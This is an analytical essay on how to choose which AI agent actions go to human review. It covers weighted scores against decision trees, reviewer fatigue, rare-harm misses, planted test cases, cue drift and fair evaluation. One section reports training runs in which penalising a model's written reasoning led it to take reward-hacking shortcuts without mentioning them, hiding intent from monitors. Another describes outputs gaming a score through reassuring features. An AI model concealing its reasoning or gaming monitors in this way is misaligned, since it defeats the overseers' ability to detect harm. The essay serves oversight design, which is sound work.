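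These figures apply if the company can collect a whole day's actions before releasing any. If agents need an answer straight away, the company has to fix the rule in advance and accept that the queue will vary from day to day. A rule that escalates 500 actions a day on average would exceed reviewers' capacity on about half the days. Aiming for 460 would cut that to roughly one day in 40, but reviewers would make one or two fewer catches a day.

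### Risk and review value

Ranking outputs by probability of harm is best only if reviewers are equally likely to catch the harm in each one. Suppose one action has a 40% chance of being harmful, but the harm is buried in a long script and a reviewer would spot it 25% of the time. Another has a 20% chance of being harmful, and a reviewer would spot the harm 90% of the time. Reviewing the first prevents 0.10 harms on average and reviewing the second prevents 0.18, so a reviewer with time for only one should review the second, even though it is less likely to be harmful.

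Park and colleagues build this into a score:

review value = risk × ease of correction × severity ÷ cost of review

The researchers tested it on their 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. They had created the errors themselves, in five ways. They also assigned each kind of error an ease of correction and a severity, and set the cost of every review to 1. The last column comes from one run with a budget of 20%.

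| Kind of error | Assumed ease of correction | Assumed severity | Left unread by the review-value queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% |
| Conclusion that doesn't match the evidence | 0.20 | 3 | 63% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |

Ranking by review value left 60.0% of the wrong answers unread, almost the same as the 60.5% for ranking by risk. After repair, however, ranking by review value left 71.6% of the wrong answers exposed, compared with 88.1% for ranking by risk. With 144 reviews, ranking by review value led to about 102 corrections and ranking by risk led to about 43.

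This test used a fixed rule, rather than corrections by people, to decide which errors counted as repairable, and it gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer. If withholding is good enough, as it often is when a reviewer can block an agent's action, the two queues perform almost equally well. The review-value queue also left a larger severity-weighted share of errors unread, 0.67 compared with 0.55 for the risk queue.

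The benefit also depends on the assumed values. Park and colleagues derived each ease-of-correction value from two ratings, and when they raised both ratings by 0.2, the review-value queue did slightly worse than the risk queue (0.888 against 0.881). A company would need to measure how often its own reviewers fix or stop each kind of error before relying on such a ranking. A weighted score can include that information as one more term, as it can severity, while a tree needs an extra step, such as releasing answers that no reviewer could check against a source.

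### Reviewers who tire

Turan simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls as the queue grows. The reviewer is perfect up to some capacity, then loses two percentage points with every further review until only one dangerous action in five gets caught:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)

He applied this to his 125 agent actions and varied the share the guard escalated. An action counted as dangerous if it needed approval or blocking.

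| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, escalating every output was worse than escalating about two thirds of them. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data from real reviewers, so the simulation shows what would follow if people tired this way and is not evidence that they do.

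The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer reads the actions. In his formula, a review can weaken only later ones. If the reviewer read the riskiest actions first, any extra low-risk actions would go to the end of the queue, so escalating more could never let more danger through. A company can sort actions this way if it reviews them in batches, but often can't with live approval gates.

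Sorting the queue by risk could help a lot. Suppose the company's reviewers catch 90% of the harmful actions they read in the first half of their 500 reads and 70% in the second half. In random order, they would stop about 114 of the 142 harmful actions in the queue. If they read the riskiest first, they would stop about 125. The tree with ranked exits does as well as the score in this example, because reviewers read every action from its first exit in the first half.

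Evidence from real workplaces supports the general worry, though it is less clear-cut than the simulation. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians who received almost 1.3 million electronic reminders. Clinicians who got one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept a given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no difference, and responses to six new reminders did not decline over time. Many of the dismissed reminders may have deserved dismissal, so the study can't show whether clinicians were acting from fatigue or good judgment. Earlier research that Ancker and colleagues cite is also mixed, and one review found no relation between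 the number of alerts and the share that doctors override.

Repeated escalations look like the easiest to cut. If an agent retries the same blocked command 20 times, a reviewer should see it only once. Escalating more selectively can also help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Stricter criteria cut the number of alerts by 75%, and staff accepted more of those that remained.

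Some users of AI agents have stopped reviewing what the agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work on people's files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, because it would otherwise have prompted them hundreds of times per session.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who kept reviewing code written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

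Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, mainly because the people who approved more also commented less. That argument is weak, since better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. They had no measure of code quality and accept that it may have improved.

### Rare harms are easy to miss

People also miss things because they seldom see them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the classic experiment, in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The largest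 shifts came from small studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

The chance that a reviewer catches a harm may therefore depend on the rule that fills the queue. In the company's 312-action queue, 44% of actions are harmful. Filling the other 188 places adds six harmful actions but lowers the harmful share to 28%. If this made reviewers slightly less alert, so that they caught 76% of harms instead of 80%, they would stop fewer harms than with the shorter queue. A drop that size is far from certain, because most of the experiments used rates of 2% to 5%, well below 28%. But the score's ability to fill a review budget exactly is of little use if reading the extra actions makes reviewers worse at judging the others.

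Sorting the queue makes this harder to judge. If reviewers read the riskiest actions first, only 3.3% of the last 188 they read are harmful, well within the range where people miss many harmful actions. Shuffling the queue spreads the harmful actions evenly but leaves more of them for tired reviewers. The company could try each order on alternate days and compare the results.

More reviewers won't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person catches a target with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three catches it with probability

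p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Voting amplifies whatever people usually do, including overlooking things.

One remedy is to plant known harmful cases in the queue. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, and telling students afterwards where it was, raised the share of other Ts they found. The improvement was mainly for Ts that resembled the planted ones, so planting file deletions might not help reviewers notice a leaked password.

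Epping and colleagues found something similar on a platform where people label medical images for prizes. In the images that counted, 20% of cells were cancerous. People missed fewer cancerous cells when 50% of the practice images with feedback showed them, rather than 20%. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

Feedback alone can increase the shift towards answering "absent". It did so in Caruso and colleagues' analysis when people were told after every item whether they had been right, probably because this kept confirming that targets were rare. Planted cases seem to work by making targets feel more common.

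Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that readers did not find more cancers when cases were planted than when two people read each scan. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention, so breaks might be a better remedy than planted cases.

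Planting is still worth trying because it would displace few catches. If the company replaced its 50 least promising reads each day with known harmful actions, it would lose fewer than two catches a day. Reviewers would make up for that loss if they caught 81% of harms instead of 80%. The planted cases would also measure the catch rate, which the company needs for its cost threshold and otherwise has to guess. After five days it would know the rate to within about five percentage points, at least for harms like the planted ones.

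### Giving reviewers a reason

With a tree, a reviewer can see why an action was escalated, for example because it cannot be undone, while a score gives the reviewer a number, such as an 84% chance of harm. There is little evidence that seeing the reason helps more, though it seems obvious that it would.

In the closest test, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024, *Explainability and Hate Speech*) had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with the offending phrases highlighted and labelled, for example as the target or a dehumanising comparison.

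| Explanation | Change in time per post | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | None detected |
| Highlighted and labelled phrases | −1.34 seconds (7.4% faster) | None detected |

Most moderators said they looked at the rule text only when in doubt, and 12% ignored it. A notice saying "The action cannot be undone" is much more like the rule text than the highlighting, because it would be the same for every irreversible action. A more useful notice would mark the command that deletes files and list those files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also supports showing a command's effects. In 31 of its reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do, and a routine-looking request to run a setup script could authorise anything inside that script.

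A weighted score can also come with such details if the system lists the cues that added most to the total and marks where they occur. Calabrese and colleagues didn't test a score alone, so their experiment can't show whether a reason helps reviewers more than a score does. People prepared the explanations used in the experiment, with deliberate errors in 10% of cases, because the best available model produced far less accurate ones.

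If the same time saving applied at the company, reviewers could read about 540 actions a day instead of 500. If they used the extra 40 reads on actions that show only cue B, they would catch one or two more harmful ones. Good explanations are probably worth having, but they are a weak reason to choose a tree over a score.

### When to ask a second person

Some decisions are important enough for two opinions, but a second reader for every output would halve the number of outputs that people can check. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose using a second person only when the first disagrees with a machine:

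1. A person and an AI system judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Let h be the probability that a person is right and m the probability that the machine is right. If all errors are independent, then

accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h)

average number of people = 2 − [hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)]

With h at 0.80 and m at 0.85, the procedure is right 91% of the time and uses an average of 1.29 people per case. A three-person majority vote that stops as soon as two people agree is right 90% of the time and uses an average of 2.32 people per case.

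Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on six existing datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. In all six, it was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the three-person vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. In five, people's judgments overlapped more with each other's than with the machine's, which helps explain why a second vote from the machine was better than one from another person.

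However, the machine alone was more accurate than the hybrid procedure in every dataset. An organisation that cared only about average accuracy on cases like these would have used the machine alone. Berger and colleagues defend the human role on other grounds, including accountability, legal requirements and the risk that a machine fails unexpectedly. The savings also apply only to organisations that already use several people per case. An organisation that uses one reviewer per case would pay more but make fewer errors.

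The procedure needs at least one person for every case, so it can't replace the rule that selects outputs for review, but it could be used within the queue. With the accuracies above, the company's 500 reads would cover about 388 actions instead of 500. The procedure would stop 126 of the roughly 138 harmful actions among them, while single reviewers would stop 114 of the 142 harmful actions in the queue of 500. Checking fewer actions more carefully would be the better use of the time, provided that the machine's judgment is a fresh one. The gain would shrink if the machine relied on the same cues that put the action in the queue or made the same mistakes as the reviewers.

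The company could also tune the machine for rare harms. If the machine labels every case harmful, a harmful action gets through only when both people miss it. Two people who each miss 51% of targets independently would both miss only 26%, whereas a majority vote makes such misses more common. This setting would also cause more false alarms, because either person could block a harmless action. None of the six datasets resembles a queue where harm is very rare, so the company would have to test this setting on its own outputs.

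## What happens when outputs change or adapt

The figures so far are for a queue that never changes. In practice, a company updates its models, gives its agents new tasks and gains new users, and any of these can make an old rule worse. Harmful actions may become rarer or more common, a cue may become a weaker sign of harm, or agents may start to fail in ways that no cue detects.

### A change in the base rate

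If the cues remain as predictive as before, a change in the base rate of harmful actions doesn't affect how the score ranks them. The tree's hit rate and false-alarm rate also stay at 68% and 1.8%, but the number of actions it escalates changes. If harmful actions rose from 200 a day to 1,000, the tree would escalate about 841 actions a day, but reviewers can read only 500. A random 500 of those would include about 404 harmful actions, while the 500 with the highest scores would include about 466.

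If the base rate falls, any rule with a preset threshold can escalate too many actions. Suppose only ten actions a day were harmful. With the old constant, the score would assign a 3.3% chance of harm to an action that only the second model flagged (cue B), although the true chance would be about 0.2%. If the company reviewed everything above its cost threshold of 1.25%, it would read about 1,800 actions aday, but only the 106 or so irreversible ones (cue A) would be worth reading. Changing the constant would correct the score, but the tree would need a new exit, because the reversible actions it escalates would have only a 1% chance of harm.

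### When a cue loses its strength

Suppose the agents start causing more of their harm in ways that staff can undo, so that cue A appears in 30% of harmful actions instead of 60%. It still appears in 1% of harmless ones, and the other cues don't change. The table shows how many of the 200 harmful actions each rule would catch if it were not adjusted. The last column covers the worst case, in which cue A is no more common in harmful actions than in harmless ones.

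| Rule | A in 60% of harmful actions | A in 30% | A in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A alone | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| Tree | 136 | 88 | 42 |
| Weighted score, 500 reads | 142 | 101 | 64 |
| Count of cues, 500 reads | 113 | 87 | 61 |

The main argument against relying on one cue is the worst case, where cue A alone does no better than picking actions at random, while the score still catches almost a third of the harm. Strong cues for AI outputs can weaken this much. When Wang moved his probe to a second set of financial questions, for example, it usually did worse than the cues it was meant to replace.

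The score also loses more than half its catches, because most of its weight was on cue A. A plain count weights every cue equally and loses a smaller share, but it has fewer catches to begin with and never exceeds the score's total. Refitting the weights would add no catches in the middle column and about six in the last one.

The tree would match the score in every column of the table if the company used the tree's spare reads on other actions that the second model flagged. The tree's disadvantage also depends on which cue fails. If the second model stopped flagging anything, the tree would still catch 120 harmful actions and the score about 129.

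A company that relies on one cue may also misread the change. When cue A drops to 30%, the number of irreversible actions falls from 218 a day to 158, of which 60 are harmful. The company would see almost the same numbers if the agents had become safer and caused half as much harm, with 159 irreversible actions a day, 60 of them harmful. It can tell the two explanations apart by also reviewing actions with weaker cues. Among the actions that show only cue B, reviewers would find about 13 harmful ones a day if cue A had weakened, and about four if harm had halved.

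### Harm that no cue covers

Suppose another 50 actions a day become harmful in a new way and show the three cues only as often as harmless actions do. The tree would catch about one of the 50 and the score about two. Refitting wouldn't help, because no weighting of these cues can distinguish the new harmful actions from harmless ones.

The company could find the new kind of harm by using 50 of its 500 daily reads on a random sample of the actions it would otherwise release. This would reduce the number of harmful actions caught by fewer than two a day. Over a month, the sample would contain about 17 harmful actions instead of the usual nine, including seven or eight of the new kind. This method is slow, but it works with either rule and gives the company examples for building a new cue.

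### The flu forecasts

Supporters of simple rules argue that these rules do best when conditions change. A complex model relies on many patterns in past data, and any of them can stop holding. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, call this the unstable-world principle, which holds that simple rules tend to work well when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways, and complex models when conditions are stable.

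One example is Google Flu Trends, which used people's web searches to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and combined them in a weighted sum. The estimates followed the official figures closely at first, but in 2009 they missed the swine flu, which spread in summer. Google increased the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google revised it twice more and closed it in 2015.

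Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that needs no fitting and predicts that this week's share of doctor visits related to flu will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The rule missed the start of each change but reflected it in the next week's forecast. Google's model was fitted to flu's usual winter pattern, and it may also have counted searches prompted by news reports as signs of illness.

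The comparison is weaker evidence for simplicity than it seems. A regression on last week's figure, with two fitted numbers, did about as well as the simple rule. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used the official figures as first published, which are closer to what a forecaster would have had, the regression did slightly better, with an average error of 0.24 against 0.27. They also tried using the figure from the same point in the previous year as the prediction. That rule is just as simple, but its average error was 0.73, nearly twice that of Google's model.

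Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that the important property of a model is how quickly it adapts. Suppose the average level of flu jumps from μ to μ*. A model built around the old average will be wrong by about μ* − μ every week until someone corrects it. A forecast that repeats last week's figure makes that error only once. But it also repeats last week's random error, which doubles the variance of the noise in the forecast. It also lags behind exponential growth. If cases double every week, it will always predict half the true number. Castle adds that complex models can also be built to adapt, and that a highly complex one won a recent forecasting competition.

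In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues agree that the useful question is which model suits which situation. In their tests, adding the latest trend made forecasts at best slightly more accurate. They are less persuaded by Castle's suggestion that strict selection of variables prevents overfitting, since Google's model failed even after 50 million queries were cut to 45 variables.

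Castle's argument is stronger for review queues. The flu rule uses a new official figure every week, whereas the company's tree has a fixed order and exits that someone chose from old data. Unless someone updates the tree, it can go out of date just as a score can.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite evidence that is closer to the company's problem, because it involves classifying cases. One rule predicts that a customer will buy again if they have bought something in the last nine months. It misclassified 23% of an airline's customers, compared with 27% for a standard statistical model, and 17% of a clothing firm's, compared with 25%. The two methods tied for an online CD retailer. The cue stays current automatically because each purchase resets it. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also describe a fast-and-frugal tree that performed competitively with logistic regression in predicting which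 banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis. This is some evidence that a tree can predict well in a crisis, but not that it predicts better than a score.

The company should keep using recent labels, whichever rule it has. But there are few recent labels, so an estimate based only on last week's will have more variance than one based on a year's.

### Reassuring features

Cues can change for reasons unrelated to the review rule, but outputs can also adapt to the rule itself, either because people learn what gets through or because training rewards a model for outputs that pass. If a rule relies on a single known cue, a harmful output can get through by not showing it. A weighted score still counts the other warning cues, but reassuring features, which don't affect a fixed trigger, can offset them.

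Suppose the company adds a reassuring cue, E, for actions that look like routine work. At first E appears in half of the harmless actions and a tenth of the harmful ones, and it is independent of the other cues. The table shows how many harmful actions the company catches in 500 reads if E becomes more common among harmful actions and the company keeps its old weights.

| Share of harmful actions that show E | Score that includes E | Score without E |
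|---|---|---|
| 10% | 148 | 142 |
| 50% | 136 | 142 |
| 100% | 120 | 142 |

The reassuring cue is worth six catches a day while it remains honest and costs up to 22 once it doesn't.

One defence is a monotone classifier, which Incer and colleagues applied to malware detection in 2018. In a monotone classifier, adding a feature can raise the score or leave it unchanged but can never lower it. For a weighted sum of yes-or-no cues, this means that no weight may be negative, because changing a cue from absent to present adds its weight to the total. More complex models have to meet the same condition:

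f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever output y shows every cue that output x shows

This turns simple dominance into a requirement. The company's original score and its tree both meet it, because an extra warning never moves an action from review to release. The pharmacy's score does not, because it subtracts two points when an answer quotes the leaflet.

The condition protects against added features but not against missing warnings. If harmful actions stop showing cue A, a monotone score will drop, as in the earlier table. The condition also discards real evidence, which at the company means six fewer catches a day. A reasonable compromise is to let a feature lower the score only if the agent can't produce it, such as a manager's approval recorded in a separate system.

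### Training against a warning cue

Training can weaken a cue even when nobody intends it to. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to scan that text for signs of misbehaviour. One such sign is a stated plan to engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. This cue is unusually strong because it describes what the model is about to do.

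In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described what happened when a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The training run was small and not part of any released model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
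| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem seemed to be shrinking if one read only the reasoning, but the solutions suggested that it was growing. In a comparable run without the reasoning in view, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

By these figures, a rule that escalates only when the reasoning mentions a shortcut could catch at most 89% of shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the number of suspicious features did, every 100 original shortcuts would have become 126, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 11 to about 46. This estimate is rough because a solution's features are an indirect measure of shortcuts.

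The result fits an earlier finding in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led models to hide their intent.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes training runs for several released models in which the system that graded their work was accidentally able to see their reasoning too. (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, and RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) OpenAI found no clear loss in how well the reasoning revealed misbehaviour, though it would expect one if the grading put strong enough pressure on the reasoning.

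In an outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect but not against a rare and important one. For one model, the affected grader handled only 1.5% of the training attempts. If the model had mentioned a dangerous aim in one in 1,000 of those attempts, and the grader had marked down exactly the ones that did, the model could have learned to leave such remarks out while OpenAI's general measure stayed the same.

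The two companies' results may differ because of how strong and how direct the pressure was. Google penalised the behaviour that the reasoning revealed, while OpenAI's graders only had access to the reasoning and seem to have made little use of it. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's policy, which is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal.

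Agents can learn to suppress the cues that either kind of review rule relies on. Training them to avoid a fixed trigger puts all the pressure on one cue, while training them to lower a weighted score spreads it over several. They can still lower the score, though, by suppressing whichever cue is easiest. A score is therefore more reliable if training leaves out some of its cues, such as checks on what an action changed rather than on how the agent described it.

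Penalising confirmed harm instead of the cue is safer, but the problem remains if all the confirmed cases come from the review queue. If the company escalated on cue A alone and trained its agents on the reviewers' verdicts, it could penalise at most the 120 harmful actions a day that are irreversible. The other 80 would go unpenalised, and training could shift harm towards actions like them. Reviewing the random sample of released actions would also help, because it would confirm some of the harms that the rule missed.

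## How to compare the two fairly

No published test fits both kinds of rule to the same cues from AI outputs, so a company that wants to know which one suits its own queue has to run the comparison itself. It could do this in five steps:

1. Give both rules the same cues.
2. Fit both to earlier outputs, with equal care over exits and cutoffs, and then leave them alone.
3. Run both on everything the agents do in a later period.
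4. Let each rule pick the same number of outputs for review.
5. Ask people to judge those outputs, mixed with a random sample that neither rule picked, without telling them which rule picked what.

Both rules need access to the same cues, because otherwise the test would compare the cues instead of the rules. The company should also keep related outputs, such as all the actions from one agent session, on the same side of the split between training and test data. Wang found that AUROC rose by up to 0.03 when questions about the same financial document appeared in both sets, which is as much as Wang gained by adding the output cues to the probe.

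A prostate cancer study described in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) is a good model for the last three steps. All 403 men in the analysis had the same three screening tests. The staff running each test didn't know the other results, and any man with a positive result was advised to have a biopsy. These men knew that at least one test was positive, but not which.

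Reviewers should also judge every output by the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks better than it is when doctors check its positive results with a superior method and its negative results with a different one. The same would happen if reviewers read the full log of an escalated action but only glanced at a released one.

### Verification bias

Most companies have labels only for the outputs that their current rule escalated, because nobody read the others. They therefore can't count the harmful outputs the rule missed, and the resulting error is called verification bias. If the company judged its tree only on the 312 actions it escalates, the tree would appear to catch all 136 harmful ones, for a hit rate of 100% instead of the true 68%. On the same labels, cue A alone would appear to catch 120 of 136, or 88%, when it actually catches 60%.

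*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which a scan flags 100 of 500 patients. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of the flagged patients and find 50 cancers, and from 40 of the 400 others and find five. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the patients without a biopsy in each group have cancer at the same rate as those with one, there are about 67 cancers among the flagged patients and 50 among the others, so the scan caught only 57%.

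This correction assumes that the unflagged patients who had a biopsy are typical of those who didn't. In the prostate study, 221 men tested negative on everything. Only one of them had a biopsy, and he had it because software had spotted a suspicious area on his scan. We can infer very little about the other 220 from his result. Day and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the people who test negative.

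The problem is worst when a rule escalates nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read all of them confirmed 23 defects. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A team that read only flagged conversations would have found none of these defects.

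### Sampling the released outputs

The tree releases about 9,688 actions a day, 64 of them harmful. A random sample of 1,000 released actions should contain about 6.6 harmful ones. If reviewers find seven, each represents 9.7 released actions (one divided by the sampling rate), so the company estimates that the tree missed 68 harmful actions and has a hit rate of 67%.

That is close to the truth, but seven cases are too few to rely on. The 95% interval runs from about 27 to 139 missed actions, which corresponds to a hit rate between 49% and 83%. Cronin and Vickers make the same point with their scan, where finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the estimated hit rate from 77% to 87%.

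| Released actions labelled | Harmful ones expected | Approximate margin of error for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | ±17 points |
| 2,800 | 18 | ±10 points |
| 11,000 | 73 | ±5 points |

The margin depends mainly on how many harmful actions reviewers find. At 50 random reads a day, the company would need 20 days for the first row and about seven months for the last.

The company can sample some actions more heavily than others if it weights each sampled action by the inverse of its sampling rate. Pinterest does this every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules, sampling more heavily from posts that are widely seen or look risky (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). If the company took half its sample from the 723 released actions that the second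 model flagged, though, its estimate would become slightly less precise, because 40 of the 64 misses are among the other 8,966.

Labelling mistakes matter more when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the apparent violations are false. If the company's reviewers wrongly called 1% of harmless actions harmful, the tree's hit rate would appear to be 46% instead of 68%. They would call only about 17 of the 1,000 sampled actions harmful, so a second person could check all of those. In another batch of Zhang and colleagues' conversations, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second review that tried to refute each one confirmed 85.

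Reviewers may also miss some of the rare harms in this sample, which would make the tree look better than it is, so the company should plant known cases here too.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Finding out which of two rules is better takes far fewer labels than measuring either one's hit rate. An action that both rules escalate or both release can't change which rule catches more harm, so the company needs to label only the actions on which the rules disagree.

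The tree and cue A alone differ only on about 94 actions a day, which the tree escalates and cue A alone releases. Reviewers would find about 16 harmful actions among those 94. To equalize the number of reviews, the company could add 94 reversible actions, chosen at random, to those cue A alone escalates, and reviewers would find about one harmful action among them. The tree is clearly better, and the company has learned this from fewer than 200 labels.

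Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, tested this approach on updates to AI models, to confirm that a new version was less than one percentage point worse than the old one. For harmless updates that changed more than about 1% of the model's answers, this typically took 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the labels were spread over all cases. Many smaller updates needed no labels, because two versions that disagree on fewer than 1% of cases must differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

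You can't calculate either rule's hit rate from the disagreements alone. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) compares two versions of a program that checks heart recordings for an irregular rhythm. The versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those. The researchers had to assume the base rate and the old version's accuracy to calculate how well the new version performed overall.

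The new version correctly cleared an estimated 87.5% of normal recordings, close to the 88.9% found in a second, fully labelled set. This agreement is less impressive because the improvement over the old version was about 15 points by the first method but 7.5 points in the second set, which came from different patients.

Equal budgets also help when you label only the cases where the rules disagree. F1, a common measure that combines hit rate and precision, depends partly on the cases where the rules agree, so the same disagreement labels can be consistent with either rule having the higher F1. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* that this can't happen when both rules flag the same number of cases.

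### Paired tests

A difference between two rules may still be due to luck. Take the altered example, in which cue A appears in 5% of harmless actions and the ordered rule no longer matches the score. With 500 reads each, each rule escalates about 90 actions a day that the other releases, provided that both break ties in the same random order. Three days of disagreements would give roughly this result:

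| Escalated by | Actions labelled | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The score only | 270 | 48 |
| The ordered rule only | 270 | 22 |

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the 70 harmful actions that one rule caught and the other missed. If the rules were equally good, each would be equally likely to have caught any one of these actions. A split at least as uneven as 48 to 22 would then happen about three times in 1,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

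Without pairing, the company would try each rule on different actions and compare hit rates of about 60% and 56%. Some of the difference would come from one rule happening to get easier cases. To have a good chance of detecting the real difference, reviewers would need to label more than 100,000 random actions for each rule, instead of 540 in total. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proves that the advantage of pairing depends on how the two systems' results vary together. Rules that share the same cues usually catch many of the same cases, which favours pairing.

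McNemar's test treats every action as a separate piece of evidence. If one faulty agent deletes 20 files in a session, those deletions are closer to one event than to 20. A paired bootstrap can allow for this:

1. Draw sessions at random from the test data, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Count the harmful actions each rule catches in them, and record the difference.
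3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Wang used this method with financial documents instead of sessions. On the smaller question set, where the test data contained only 70 to 146 wrong answers, the intervals still extended about 12 points on either side of the estimate.

The company should decide in advance how many days to test. If it checks the result every evening and stops as soon as one rule is ahead, it will too often pick a rule that was ahead only by chance. Balachandran uses intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at them, but these need more data.

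A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two rules are equally good. In *Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache* (2026), a classifier agreed with experts on 76% of 50 documents, compared with 82% for the existing labels. McNemar's test found no significant difference, but the interval for the difference ran from 16 points worse to 4 points better. Finding no disagreement at all between two tools is more informative. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* reports that its tool correctly identified 34 cases of delay that a plain language model missed, and missed none that the plain model identified. But when the language model also had a structured set of medical concepts, it and the tool were right on exactly the same cases, so that test gives no reason to prefer the more complicated tool.

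### Comparisons that mislead

A tuned tree can beat a risk score simply because nobody adjusted the score's default cutoff. This may have happened in some of the published comparisons with machine-learning methods.

AUROC measures the whole ranking, but reviewers with a fixed budget read only the top of it. When Bachar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on videos, their weighted score had a lower AUROC than the best single cue but also a lower cost ($40 compared with $51). The cost comparison is also flawed, because the score escalated 20 labels and the single cue escalated 90. Neither measure shows which rule would catch more errors with the same number of reviews.

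If the company made cue A a fixed trigger, it would record 120 harmful actions a day as caught by the trigger, although the score would have escalated all of them. The test should credit a trigger only with the harmful actions that the score would have missed.

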